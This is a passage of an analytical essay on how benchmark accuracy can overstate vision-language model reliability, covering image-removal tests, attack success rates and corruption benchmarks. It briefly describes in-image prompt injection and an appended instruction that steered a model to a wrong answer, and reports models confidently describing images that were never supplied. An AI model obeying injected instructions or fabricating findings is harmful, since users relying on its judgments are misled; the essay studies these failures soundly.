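# Does benchmark accuracy overstate the reliability of vision-language models in decision support?

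## What benchmark accuracy measures and what decision support requires

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and returns text or a choice from a list of options. Some papers call these systems multimodal large language models. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all do this, and research groups have released many smaller models whose parameters anyone can download. People use VLMs to interpret X-rays, invoices, product photographs and road scenes. Decision support means using a model's output to inform a choice that a person or a workflow then makes.

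Developers mostly judge a VLM by its accuracy on public benchmarks. Suppose an insurer wants a VLM to sort photographs of damaged cars into four repair categories, and the developer reports 92% accuracy on a benchmark of comparable questions. The insurer would like to conclude that the next answer has a 92% chance of being right. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on which images were in the benchmark and who supplies the images once the insurer is using the model.

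### From picture to answer

Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, describe most current VLMs as combining an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder divides the image into a grid of square patches, typically 14, 16 or 32 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Most developers take the encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or from a related model. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images to place each image's vector close to the vector for its own caption and far from those for other captions.

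A language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it learned to work with vectors for pieces of text. The connector converts the image vectors into a form the language model can use. In the simplest designs, it is a single linear map. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the encoder g as turning the image X into patch features Z = g(X), and the connector P as turning those into visual embeddings H = P(Z). The language model receives H and the embedded words of the question in one sequence, then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some designs instead feed the image vectors into the language model's inner layers, but the process is otherwise much the same.

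This design creates several weaknesses. The language model brings so much knowledge from its training on text that it can produce a plausible answer even when the image vectors contribute little. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite earlier research that traces hallucination in VLMs to this reliance on language, with the image having less influence as the answer grows longer. The language model also receives only vectors, not pixels. If blur erases a crack before the encoder has turned the patch into a vector, no later stage can recover it, and a change to the pixels that alters the vectors can also change the answer. The model processes words in the image the same way as the rest of the image, which makes in-image injection possible, in which someone places text in an image and the model treats it as an instruction.

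### What the average contains

A multiple-choice image benchmark is a fixed list of items, each with an image, a question, answer options and a reference answer. The evaluator runs the model on every item, scores each answer 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and takes the mean. With unaltered inputs, that mean is the model's clean accuracy.

If the 92% comes from 500 items, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval is narrow, from roughly 90% to 94%. But the interval only accounts for chance in which 500 items were drawn from a larger pool of similar ones. It does not cover differences between that pool and another, such as photographs that drivers take at the roadside at night.

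Even within the pool, mean accuracy omits information that a decision-maker would want. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. For one of their measures, they run each task several times, compute the share p of successful runs, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. A system that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while a system with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.36, although both have 80% accuracy. Users can learn which tasks to keep away from the first system, but they can't do this with the second because it is equally likely to fail on any task.

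Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether stated confidence matches actual success, how far performance drops under small changes to the input, and how much harm failures do. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that overall reliability improved only a little while accuracy rose. They tested agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) rather than VLMs answering questions about pictures, and they did not test attacks. Their overall reliability score is an equally weighted average of several measures, and a different weighting could change the trend. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that reliability improves automatically with accuracy.

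The engineering definition of reliability in Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, is a better starting point for decision support. They treat average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability. Under their definition, a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and conditions for which the claim holds, including hostile ones) and evidence gathered for that envelope. The insurer, for instance, would have to decide whether calling structural damage cosmetic is a worse failure than the reverse. It would also have to list the phones, weather and camera angles it expects, and say whether claimants might tamper with their pictures. The 92% would then count as evidence for the part of the envelope that the benchmark images resemble. They add that the evidence is no longer valid when the system changes, so a new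 model version or a reworded prompt requires retesting the affected parts.

### How a score can overstate reliability

The case against relying on the benchmark figure runs as follows:

1. Benchmarks consist largely of curated images.
2. Images in use are sometimes degraded or unusual, and sometimes come from a person with an interest in the answer.
3. A model's accuracy on such images can be much lower than on curated ones.
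4. So the benchmark score can overstate how often the model will be right in use.

The first step is fairly safe, since benchmark builders need items whose correct answers are certain and have reason to drop pictures that nobody can read. The second varies with the deployment. A claimant gains money if the model mistakes a dent for a bent frame, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that real adversaries may have little financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs, though researchers often cite that threat. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which has to be tested empirically and differs by model, task and type of change.

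Benchmark accuracy can overstate a model's reliability, but it can also understate it. A benchmark of examination-style questions may well be harder than an insurer's daily work, in which case the model will do better in use than its score suggests. Nobody knows the direction or size of the error before testing the model on images like those in use.

A benchmark score can overstate a model's reliability in three ways. The model may answer correctly without using the image, because the question and options reveal the answer or because general knowledge is enough. Evaluators check for this by withholding the image. The model may also lose accuracy under ordinary variation, such as blur, compression, poor light or a rare object. Testing for this requires images that nobody has optimised to fool the model. Finally, the model may lose accuracy under attack, when someone searches for the change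 that reduces accuracy the most, so evaluators must search for such changes too.

A good result on one of these tests does not carry over to the others. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that return choices, judgments or scores directly. Edits to the input, such as misspellings and rewordings, led one text model to a wrong choice in only 11.4% of cases, the lowest rate reported. When the researchers appended an instruction naming a wrong answer, the same model picked that answer in 55.3% of cases. They had selected these attacks partly because they worked on several other models, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a typical attack succeeds, but the gap between them is hard to dismiss.

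The tests also interact. A model that answers from the question alone will give the same answer however much anyone blurs or attacks the image, so it will look very robust but would be useless to the insurer. Points earned without the image therefore inflate scores on clean, degraded and attacked images, which is a good reason to check for them first.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

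Robust accuracy is the share of questions that a model still answers correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated threat model, meaning a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the attack achieves its aim. When evaluators count ASR only on questions that the model first answered correctly, and an attack succeeds whenever the answer becomes wrong, the two are linked:

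robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

A question that the model gets wrong on the clean image also counts as wrong under attack, since the attacker can leave the image unchanged. The attack then turns the fraction ASR of the correct answers into wrong ones, and the share of questions still answered correctly is the robust accuracy. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) break down the errors of a two-class classifier in the same way. Robust error is the sum of natural error (mistakes on clean inputs) and boundary error (inputs that the classifier gets right but that an attacker can alter to cause a wrong answer).

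Suppose a tester finds an attack success rate (ASR) of 62% against the insurer's model. Without the attack, the model gets 920 out of 1,000 photographs right. The attack makes it get about 570 of those wrong and leaves about 350 right, so robust accuracy is 0.92 × 0.38, or about 35%.

The denominator matters more than it might seem. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the clean answer must be correct before an attack can count. The same reported 62% is compatible with three different robust accuracies:

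| What the 62% counts | Robust accuracy at 92% clean |
|---|---|
| Right answers that turn wrong, as a share of questions first answered correctly | about 35% |
| Right answers that turn wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% |
| All wrong answers under attack, as a share of all questions | 38% |

When a paper tests several altered versions of each image, ASR can be calculated in two ways. Lan and colleagues define a per-sample rate, which counts an attack as successful if any version of the input causes an error, and a per-candidate rate, which counts every version separately. If a tester makes ten versions of each photograph and exactly one of each ten causes an error, the per-sample ASR is 100% and the per-candidate ASR is 10%. Only the per-sample rate fits the formula, because an attacker needs just one version that works. The formula also fails for a targeted ASR, which counts only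 errors that match the attacker's chosen answer, because a model can miss that answer and still be wrong. In Lan and colleagues' tests of injected text, one model, Bosun, gave a wrong answer in 47.9% of cases and the attacker's answer in 41.1%.

Clean and robust accuracy together give an expected error rate for a mixed stream of images. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, then

expected error = (1 − q)(1 − clean accuracy) + q(1 − robust accuracy)

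With 92% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 35% robust accuracy, the insurer expects an error rate of 8% if nobody attacks. The rate rises to 8.6% at q = 1% and 13.7% at q = 10%, and it doubles to 16% when about one photograph in seven comes from an attacker. The same calculation works for ordinary degradation if q is the share of blurred images and accuracy on those images replaces robust accuracy. It assumes that the attacked photographs are otherwise like the rest and that every error costs the same.

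### An average error rate and a guarantee against an opponent

On these numbers, the insurer might not be concerned, because the error rate hardly changes if one claimant in a hundred cheats. But q is not fixed, because a claimant who finds an alteration that works can reuse it or share it, and will use it on the claims where a wrong answer pays most. An insurer can budget for an 8% error rate when the errors are unrelated to who profits, but a weakness that people deliberately seek out is much harder to price.

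Concern about deliberately induced errors of this kind goes back to image classifiers. In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely perceptible changes, found by optimisation, made neural networks misclassify pictures they had previously classified correctly. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a fast way to generate them in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and researchers then spent years developing new attacks and defences.

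Szegedy and colleagues also compared optimised changes with random ones, on small networks that read handwritten digits. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. They proposed that adversarial examples sit in small pockets that random sampling around an image almost never hits. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, later explained this gap mathematically for classifiers whose decision boundaries are not too sharply curved. Because these were simple classifiers, the results don't establish how large the gap is in a current VLM.

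The two kinds of reliability differ by one operation in the formula. For average-case reliability, a tester draws an image, draws a random disturbance and averages the error over both. Worst-case reliability keeps the average over images but replaces the average over disturbances with a maximum, which Carlini and colleagues write as

E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) < ε of L(f(x′), y) ]

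Here x is the image, y the correct answer, f the model, L the loss (a measure of error), and D the distance between the original and the altered image x′. The perturbation budget ε is often a limit on how much any single pixel value can change. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by up to 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the whole expression equals one minus the true robust accuracy.

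Replacing the average with a maximum changes what testing can establish. A few hundred or a few thousand random draws usually give a decent estimate of an average, but they are almost useless for finding a rare failure. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Testers usually can't compute the maximum exactly either, so published robust accuracies depend on the strongest attack tried. A better attack can only lower them, provided that the correct answer is still recoverable from the altered images.

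A worst-case error rate is meaningful only if the budget, the largest change allowed to an input, is too small to change the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which a classifier makes no errors on clean inputs but has a robust error of 100%. The correct label in their example alternates over intervals as wide as the budget, so a permitted change can move an input to where the other label is correct. The classifier then labels the altered input correctly, but the formula counts its answer as an error. The gap between the two error rates therefore doesn't show that clean accuracy overstates the classifier's reliability.

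The kind of reliability a deployment needs depends mostly on where its images come from. A clinic whose staff take the photographs learns most from average accuracy on its own imperfect pictures, while an insurer that accepts uploads from claimants also needs to know worst-case performance. Carlini and colleagues argue that worst-case tests are useful even when there is no attacker, because a system that withstands a determined attacker will probably withstand random variation as well. But a model that fails under optimised changes may still do well on every photograph the clinic ever takes, since random variation seldom produces the inputs an attacker searches for.

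## Checking that the score depends on the image

An insurer who reads that a VLM sorts damaged cars with 92% accuracy will assume that the model got its answers from the photographs. That may not be true. If each benchmark question comes with a claim description such as "hit a wall at 50 km/h, airbags deployed", the model could often pick the right repair category from the words alone, and the 92% would reveal little about how well it reads a dent. A tester can find out in five steps:

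1. Run the benchmark as usual and keep the answer to every question, not only the average.
2. Run it again with the images withheld and everything else unchanged, including the prompt. The share of correct answers is now the image-removed accuracy.
3. Compare that figure with what guessing would earn. With k options, random guessing earns 1/k on average. But if 60% of the reference answers are "cosmetic", a model that always picks "cosmetic" earns 60%, and that is the figure to beat.
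4. Shuffle the answer options, then replace the wrong ones with other plausible ones, and repeat both runs each time.
5. Pair the question with a different image that makes another of the listed options correct, and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

Withholding the image and changing the options both measure how much the text reveals about the answer. Swapping the image creates a conflict between the image and the text, so it is the better test of which one determines the model's answer.

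### Medical quiz questions without the pictures

Researchers at Microsoft ran all of these checks on medical quiz questions from two journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, and the figures here come from their 2025 preprint. They used 743 NEJM questions and picked out 175 that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. With five options, random guessing would score 20% on average.

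| Model | All NEJM, with image | All NEJM, no image | Image-dependent, with image | Image-dependent, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-5 answered two thirds of the *NEJM* questions correctly without the images. The images mattered even less on the 1,141 *JAMA* questions, where removing them lowered its accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9%. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks after these tests judged *JAMA* to be mostly solvable from the text. A tester can ask specialists for such a rating before running any model, and treat a high score on text-solvable questions as weak evidence of visual skill.

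The result on the image-dependent questions is more surprising. Many of them contain little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and five diseases, yet GPT-5 got 66 of 175 right, when random guessing would average 35. The clinicians may have misjudged a few questions, but the difference is too large to be sampling error.

GPT-4o's 3.4% has a different explanation, since blind guessing would score far higher. The model mostly refused to answer, replying that it could not see an image, and the researchers scored refusals as wrong answers. For an insurer, refusing is the right behaviour when a photograph is missing. Low accuracy without images can therefore result either from refusals or from questions that don't reveal their answers, so testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

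### How much of the score remains

A simple summary is the raw share of the score that remains without the images, A₀/A₁, where A₁ is the accuracy with images and A₀ is the accuracy without them. For GPT-5 on all the NEJM questions, this share is 67.56/80.89, or 84%.

The raw share is too generous to the text, because even a model that knew nothing would retain something. Subtracting the chance level c from both figures corrects for this:

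corrected share = (A₀ − c) / (A₁ − c)

With c = 20%, GPT-5's corrected share is 47.56/60.89, or 78%. The correction lowers the share more on the image-dependent questions, from 37.71/66.28, or 57%, to 17.71/46.28, or 38%. The raw share is more misleading when questions have fewer options. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them retains 71% of its score, although its corrected share is zero.

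The 78% measures how well GPT-5 does from the text alone. The model may still use the image when it has one, so the 78% is not necessarily the part of its score that it earned without looking. When the text and the image point to the same answer, a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Similarly, a radiologist who knows that a patient is a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss could guess many diagnoses before opening the scan, but that wouldn't mean she ignores scans.

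The two runs give a lower limit on the image's influence. GPT-5 answered about 601 of the 743 questions correctly with images and 502 without, a net gain of 99, so the images changed at least that many answers. The true number may be much larger, because an image can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the two kinds of change cancel in the average. Keeping the answer to every question from both runs makes it possible to count each kind separately. If the insurer's model gains 150 correct answers from the photographs and loses 50, the net gain of 100 hides the 50 questions it got wrong only when it had the photographs.

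### Changing the answer options

The Microsoft researchers next used the 175 image-dependent questions to investigate how models answered correctly without images. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's text-only accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0% and raised its accuracy with images from 66.3% to 70.9%. They took this as a sign that the model had been using the position of the answer. But the drop amounts to ten questions and the gain to eight, and o4-mini's text-only score didn't change, so I would not rely much on this result.

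Replacing the wrong options had a much clearer effect. The researchers swapped one, two, three and then all four for plausible alternatives, keeping the correct answer in place. GPT-5's text-only accuracy fell at each stage, from 37.7% to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and 20.0%, which is exactly chance. With images, its accuracy rose to 90.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini also ended near chance without images and above 85% with them.

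So the points models scored from the text alone depended on the original wrong options. The quiz writers may have chosen wrong options that are easy to rule out, or that cluster around the right one in a way a model can detect. Or the models may have been trained on these published quizzes. When the question is only "What is the diagnosis?", only the list of five diseases identifies the item, so changing the list would make a memorised answer harder to retrieve. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither advantage would help with a new patient.

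The rise to 90.9% with images is less impressive than it looks, because the replacement options were presumably easier to rule out from the picture than the quiz writers' original ones. In another variant, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "unknown", and GPT-5's text-only accuracy rose to 42.9%. They suggest that models work by elimination. A simpler explanation is that a model that never picks "unknown" is guessing among four options instead of five, which raises chance accuracy from 20% to 25%.

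### Swapping the image

For the last test, the researchers took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one showing a disease from the wrong answer options. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%. The researchers concluded that the leading models rely more on learned associations between images and answers than on interpreting the image.

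The drop is large, but 51.7% is still strong evidence that GPT-5 uses the image. If it had ignored the new pictures and repeated its earlier answers, the 83.3% that had been right would all now be wrong, and it could have scored at most 16.7%. It scored 35 percentage points higher than that, so the new picture must have changed its answer in at least about a third of cases.

The rest of the drop has more than one possible cause. The researchers found the substitute images through Google's image search and checked by hand that each matched its disease, but a matching picture can still be harder to read than the original. NEJM's editors pick images that show a condition clearly, while an image search may return unclear ones. In one of the published examples, the researchers replaced a picture of a brain malformation with one of a cerebral aneurysm, and all five models answered "Paget disease",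 which was neither the old answer nor the new one. Their agreement on the same unexpected answer looks more like a problem with the picture than reliance on a shortcut.

A tester who repeats this experiment can resolve much of the uncertainty by sorting the errors. A model that keeps the original answer after the swap is following the text or its memory, while one that switches to a third option has reacted to the picture and misread it. Having specialists answer the swapped questions first also helps, as a label check that the correct answer can still be recovered from the altered input. With only 40 questions, the 95% interval around 51.7% would run from roughly 36% to 67% even if every substitute were perfect.

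The Microsoft researchers also averaged the five tests into a single robustness score, which is best not used because two of its components conflict. One lowers a model's score if its accuracy falls when the images are removed. The other lowers it if accuracy on the image-dependent questions stays above chance without images. A model that depends on images, as it should, therefore loses points on the first component and gains them on the second.

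### Answers about images that nobody supplied

GPT-4o tends to refuse questions when the image is missing, but many other models do not. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to number plates, and sent them to leading models with no image attached. They used GPT-5 to check each reply for any uncertainty or acknowledgement that the image was missing. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

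The replies were often very specific. GPT-5 wrote a normal report on a chest X-ray that did not exist, and Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. The researchers also prompted Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, and it gave diseases, some of them emergencies, far more often than normal findings. That prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so the result applies more to software that drops a file but still reports it as sent than to a user who forgets to upload one. The models flagged the missing image more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that businesses build on. Because models can fabricate findings in this way, it is important to check during use that an image arrived.

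Asadi and colleagues then measured how much this behaviour adds to scores on six benchmarks: MMMU-Pro (university subjects), Video-MMMU and Video-MME (video), VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions). They ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without the images. Without the images, the models retained 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

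These shares are not corrected for chance, and the 430 VQA-RAD questions are all yes/no. The researchers also state that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. By their own counts, this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA. It answered 335 of the 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 32%, and 68.8% with them, a gain of almost 37 points. Its gain on MedXpertQA-MM also exceeded its accuracy without images, though by a smaller margin.

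Two further experiments suggest that the wording of the prompt affects the result of the image-removed test. In one, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that a model told to guess reasons more cautiously and makes less use of hidden patterns in the questions, though they acknowledge that this is an inference. The result comes from only one model, but a tester who announces that the image is missing may underestimate how well a model can score from the text alone. In the other experiment, naming the benchmark in the prompt, as the main runs did, raised Gemini 3 Pro's text-only accuracy on the two benchmarks where the researchers checked.

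In the other experiment, they trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On unseen test questions, it beat the leading VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with radiologists favors the model, because it had learned the benchmark's patterns in training and they had not. Still, the result shows that a model can get a top score on ReXVQA without looking at an X-ray, so a top score doesn't prove that a model has read the images. It doesn't show that the larger models get their scores the same way.

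### Removing the questions that need no image

If some questions can be answered without the image, an obvious remedy is to delete them. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure for this, which they call B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the full benchmark without images, and list the questions that each one answers correctly.
2. Delete every question that appears on at least one of the lists.
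3. As an option, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted ones, and delete whatever it can answer too.
4. Run all the models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

They applied it, without the optional step, to three benchmarks using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It removed about three quarters of each benchmark. Accuracy with images on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1 and from 68.8% to 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell much less, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 68%.

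The trouble is that a correct answer without the image may simply be lucky. If n models guess independently among k options, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

If each question has five options, three guessing models would delete 49% of a benchmark even if the text gave away nothing. Four would delete 59%, and ten would delete 89%. The cleaned benchmark therefore depends on how many models are used and which ones. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the resulting scores are valid only for comparing the models that took part.

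Luck seems to have played a large role on MicroVQA. If the text gave away the answers to one fixed group of questions, the three models would mostly get the same questions right without images. Given each model's score without images, 79% of the benchmark would have been deleted if the models had succeeded on unrelated sets of questions, and 77% actually was. On the other two benchmarks, the sets overlapped more.

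B-Clean also removes questions on which the image helped. With images, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 717 MicroVQA questions correctly, but only about 56 of those were among the 240 left after cleaning. B-Clean removed the other 661, yet Gemini 3 Pro had answered only 335 questions correctly without images. So it got at least 326 of the removed questions right with the image and wrong without it. B-Clean removed them because some other model had answered them from the text. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 23.2% on the cleaned set is close to the 20% expected from guessing, but it doesn't show that the model can't read microscope images.

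The cleaned rankings need similar care. The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, which the researchers take as a sign that points earned from the text alone had distorted the original order. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout. The gaps between the two models that swapped were only one or two percentage points on about 500 questions or fewer, so the changes could easily be chance.

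A more cautious version would run each model several times without images, reshuffle the options each time, and delete only the questions that a model nearly always gets right. A model picking at random among five options has less than a 1% chance of being right at least four times out of five. This version would still delete a question if a model kept choosing the same answer and it happened to be correct, but it would keep many of the questions that B-Clean deletes because of a lucky guess. It would be easier for the insurer to keep its whole benchmark and report accuracy both with and without the photographs.

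### Using the image without looking at the right part

A model can also fall to chance without images and still attend too little to what matters in them. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven downloadable models on three benchmarks, mainly POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether a named object is in the picture. Without an image, all the models' accuracy dropped close to chance, so by this test the scores depend on the image.

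The researchers then randomly deleted 75% of the image vectors passed to the language model. Accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3% for two of the four models, and the other two showed no steady decline. That may just mean the vectors are redundant, since the encoder has already mixed information from different patches. So they also took POPE questions where the object was present, located it in the picture with segmentation software, and blacked out either its exact shape or the whole rectangle around it.

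Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 96% of these questions on the original images, 90% after the researchers blacked out the object, and 74% after they blacked out the rectangle around it. Molmo-7B's rate fell further, from 94% to 67% and 46%. Blacking out only the object is a weak test because a black shape with the outline of a baseball glove still looks like a baseball glove. Blacking out the rectangle removes the outline, and the models then said "yes" less often, but they often still inferred the object from the rest of the scene.

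Replacing the object with an unrelated one avoids the problem of the outline. If the edit worked, the correct answer is always "no", but the six models tested still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. The researchers also measured the models' preference for "yes" as its log-probability minus that of "no". This difference shrank when the object was replaced but usually stayed positive, so the models' answers did not reflect their lower confidence.

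Even when offered an explicit "unknown" option, six of the seven models never chose it when there was no image, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. Gemma-12B and Qwen3-32B chose "unknown" for about 80% of images under heavy noise but never when there was no image, so how often a model abstains on noisy images is a poor guide to how often it abstains when the image is missing, and vice versa.

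For the insurer, the equivalent failure would be a model that calls damage structural because it sees broken glass on the road and a tow truck in the background. Such a model would pass the image-removed test. The insurer could detect the problem by covering the damaged panel in a few hundred photographs and counting how many answers stay the same. Some answers should stay the same, though, because broken glass is evidence of a hard impact.

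### Whether newer models have outgrown the problem

Critics of the Microsoft study object that its models were outdated by publication. OpenAI released GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, in August 2025, and a journal version of the study did not appear until June 2026. The study's results partly support the objection, because newer models did better under several of the tests. With swapped images, GPT-5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. Its score fell much further, however, because it had started at 83.3% and GPT-4o at 36.7%. Ranking models by the size of the drop would therefore favor GPT-4o, even though it scored lower both before and after the swap.

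*Mirage* extends the comparison to slightly later models. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy with images rose on all three benchmarks used for B-Clean, and accuracy without them fell. On MicroVQA, the raw share of accuracy retained without images fell from 71% to 47%. This is a real improvement if the newer model guesses less well because it relies more on the image, but more frequent refusals would produce the same figures. Asadi and colleagues also found that, in some cases, the newest version of a model described missing images more often than its predecessors did.

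Neither study covers the models that businesses were adopting in late 2026, so the exact percentages should not be applied to those models. This limits the findings about the benchmarks much less. If a small text-only model can top a chest X-ray benchmark, a high score on it doesn't show whether a VLM used the images, however good that VLM is, and a more capable language model may be even better at exploiting clues in the text. An insurer choosing a new model can run the benchmark on it without the images, for about the same cost as the original run, instead of relying on old results.

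## Testing with degraded images and unusual cases

Suppose the insurer has run its benchmark without the photographs and confirmed that the model's answers depend on them. The benchmark photographs are probably still better than the ones drivers will upload, which may be dark, blurred, tilted or heavily compressed. Other uploads will be sharp but show kinds of damage the model has rarely seen. These need separate tests, because blurring photographs of ordinary dents doesn't test how the model handles unusual damage.

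### Choosing corruptions and severities

A corruption is a change to an image that nobody optimised against the model, such as blur, noise or compression. Software can simulate dozens of them, and the ones worth testing are those that can happen on the image's way to the model. A driver's hand shakes, the phone adds noise in poor light, and the app that sends the picture compresses it. A hospital would instead test for scanner noise and patients who move, and a carmaker for fog, snow and rain. The insurer could proceed as follows:

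1. Collect a few hundred photographs as they actually arrive, and record what is wrong with each.
2. For each common fault, set a low severity that matches the typical faulty photograph and a high one that matches the worst photograph staff would still accept.
3. Have people answer the questions from the degraded versions, as a label check. Where they can't, the right response is to call the photograph unreadable, and the tester should score the model on that instead.
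4. Apply each fault alone to the same test photographs, then try the combinations that occur together, and keep every answer.
5. Report the mean loss of accuracy, and also the largest loss with the fault that caused it.

The insurer can use the mean accuracy loss, weighted by how common each fault is, to estimate how many extra errors to expect. The largest loss shows which photographs to reject or repair, even if the fault is too rare to change the mean much. When a tester tries many faults, the largest measured loss is partly due to chance and needs to be confirmed on new photographs. Good results on random noise are weak evidence that a model can handle noise chosen by an attacker.

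### Small average losses and large worst ones

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 types of change to benchmark images. They applied 42 of these at three levels of severity. The other seven, such as mirroring, were either on or off, which makes 133 settings in total. They tested downloadable models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. The test used 869 questions from MMBench, which tests general understanding of pictures, and 532 from MMMU-Pro.

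The table shows one model from each family on MMBench. The mean losses follow from the relative losses that Saxena and colleagues published.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean loss, 133 settings | Largest loss at low severity | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 points | 6.1 points | 29.4 points |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 points | 6.3 points | 33.9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 2.8 points | 10.7 points | 32.1 points |
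| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 points | 10.8 points | 30.5 points |

Molmo2-8B has one of the smaller mean losses in the main comparison but the largest single loss of any model. A report that gave only the mean would therefore mislead a user whose images have the fault that causes that largest loss.

Enlarging the image by a factor of six lowered every model's accuracy on MMBench more than any other change did. Strong elastic distortion, which warps the picture, came second. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such changes disturb the patches that the image encoder expects. They may be right, but enlarging a picture deletes nothing, and a person would still answer correctly. Software that crops or shrinks oversized pictures could also cause the loss, so a tester should first check what reaches the model. If the software is the cause, the insurer could fix the problem without changing the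 model.

Some of the other drops in score may come from an outdated answer key rather than from model errors. Turning images upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, inverting the colours by 10.1 and mirroring by 6.9. These changes can alter the correct answer when a question asks what colour a car is or which side of it has a dent. A model that describes the altered picture accurately is then marked wrong under the original key.

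Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity only weakly predicts difficulty, and their results support this for comparisons between types of degradation. Glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels, lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points at its lowest severity, while heavy JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point. Within a single type, however, severity predicts the loss fairly well on MMBench. Across the 42 types with graded severity, the average loss rose from about 0.7 points at low severity to 1.9 at medium and 4.5 at high. The average rank correlation between severity and loss was 0.71, where 1 means that the loss always rises with severity.

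On MMMU-Pro, that correlation was only 0.34. Because they fixed the random seeds, the researchers rule out sampling variance and attribute the reversals to the models. Fixed seeds make a run repeatable, but another sample of 532 questions could still put the severities in a different order. Most losses on MMMU-Pro were small, and one percentage point is only about five questions.

Losses on MMMU-Pro were small partly because the models needed the images less. Withholding them cost 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide each loss by what the image contributes:

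relative corruption error = (A₁ − A_c) / (A₁ − A₀)

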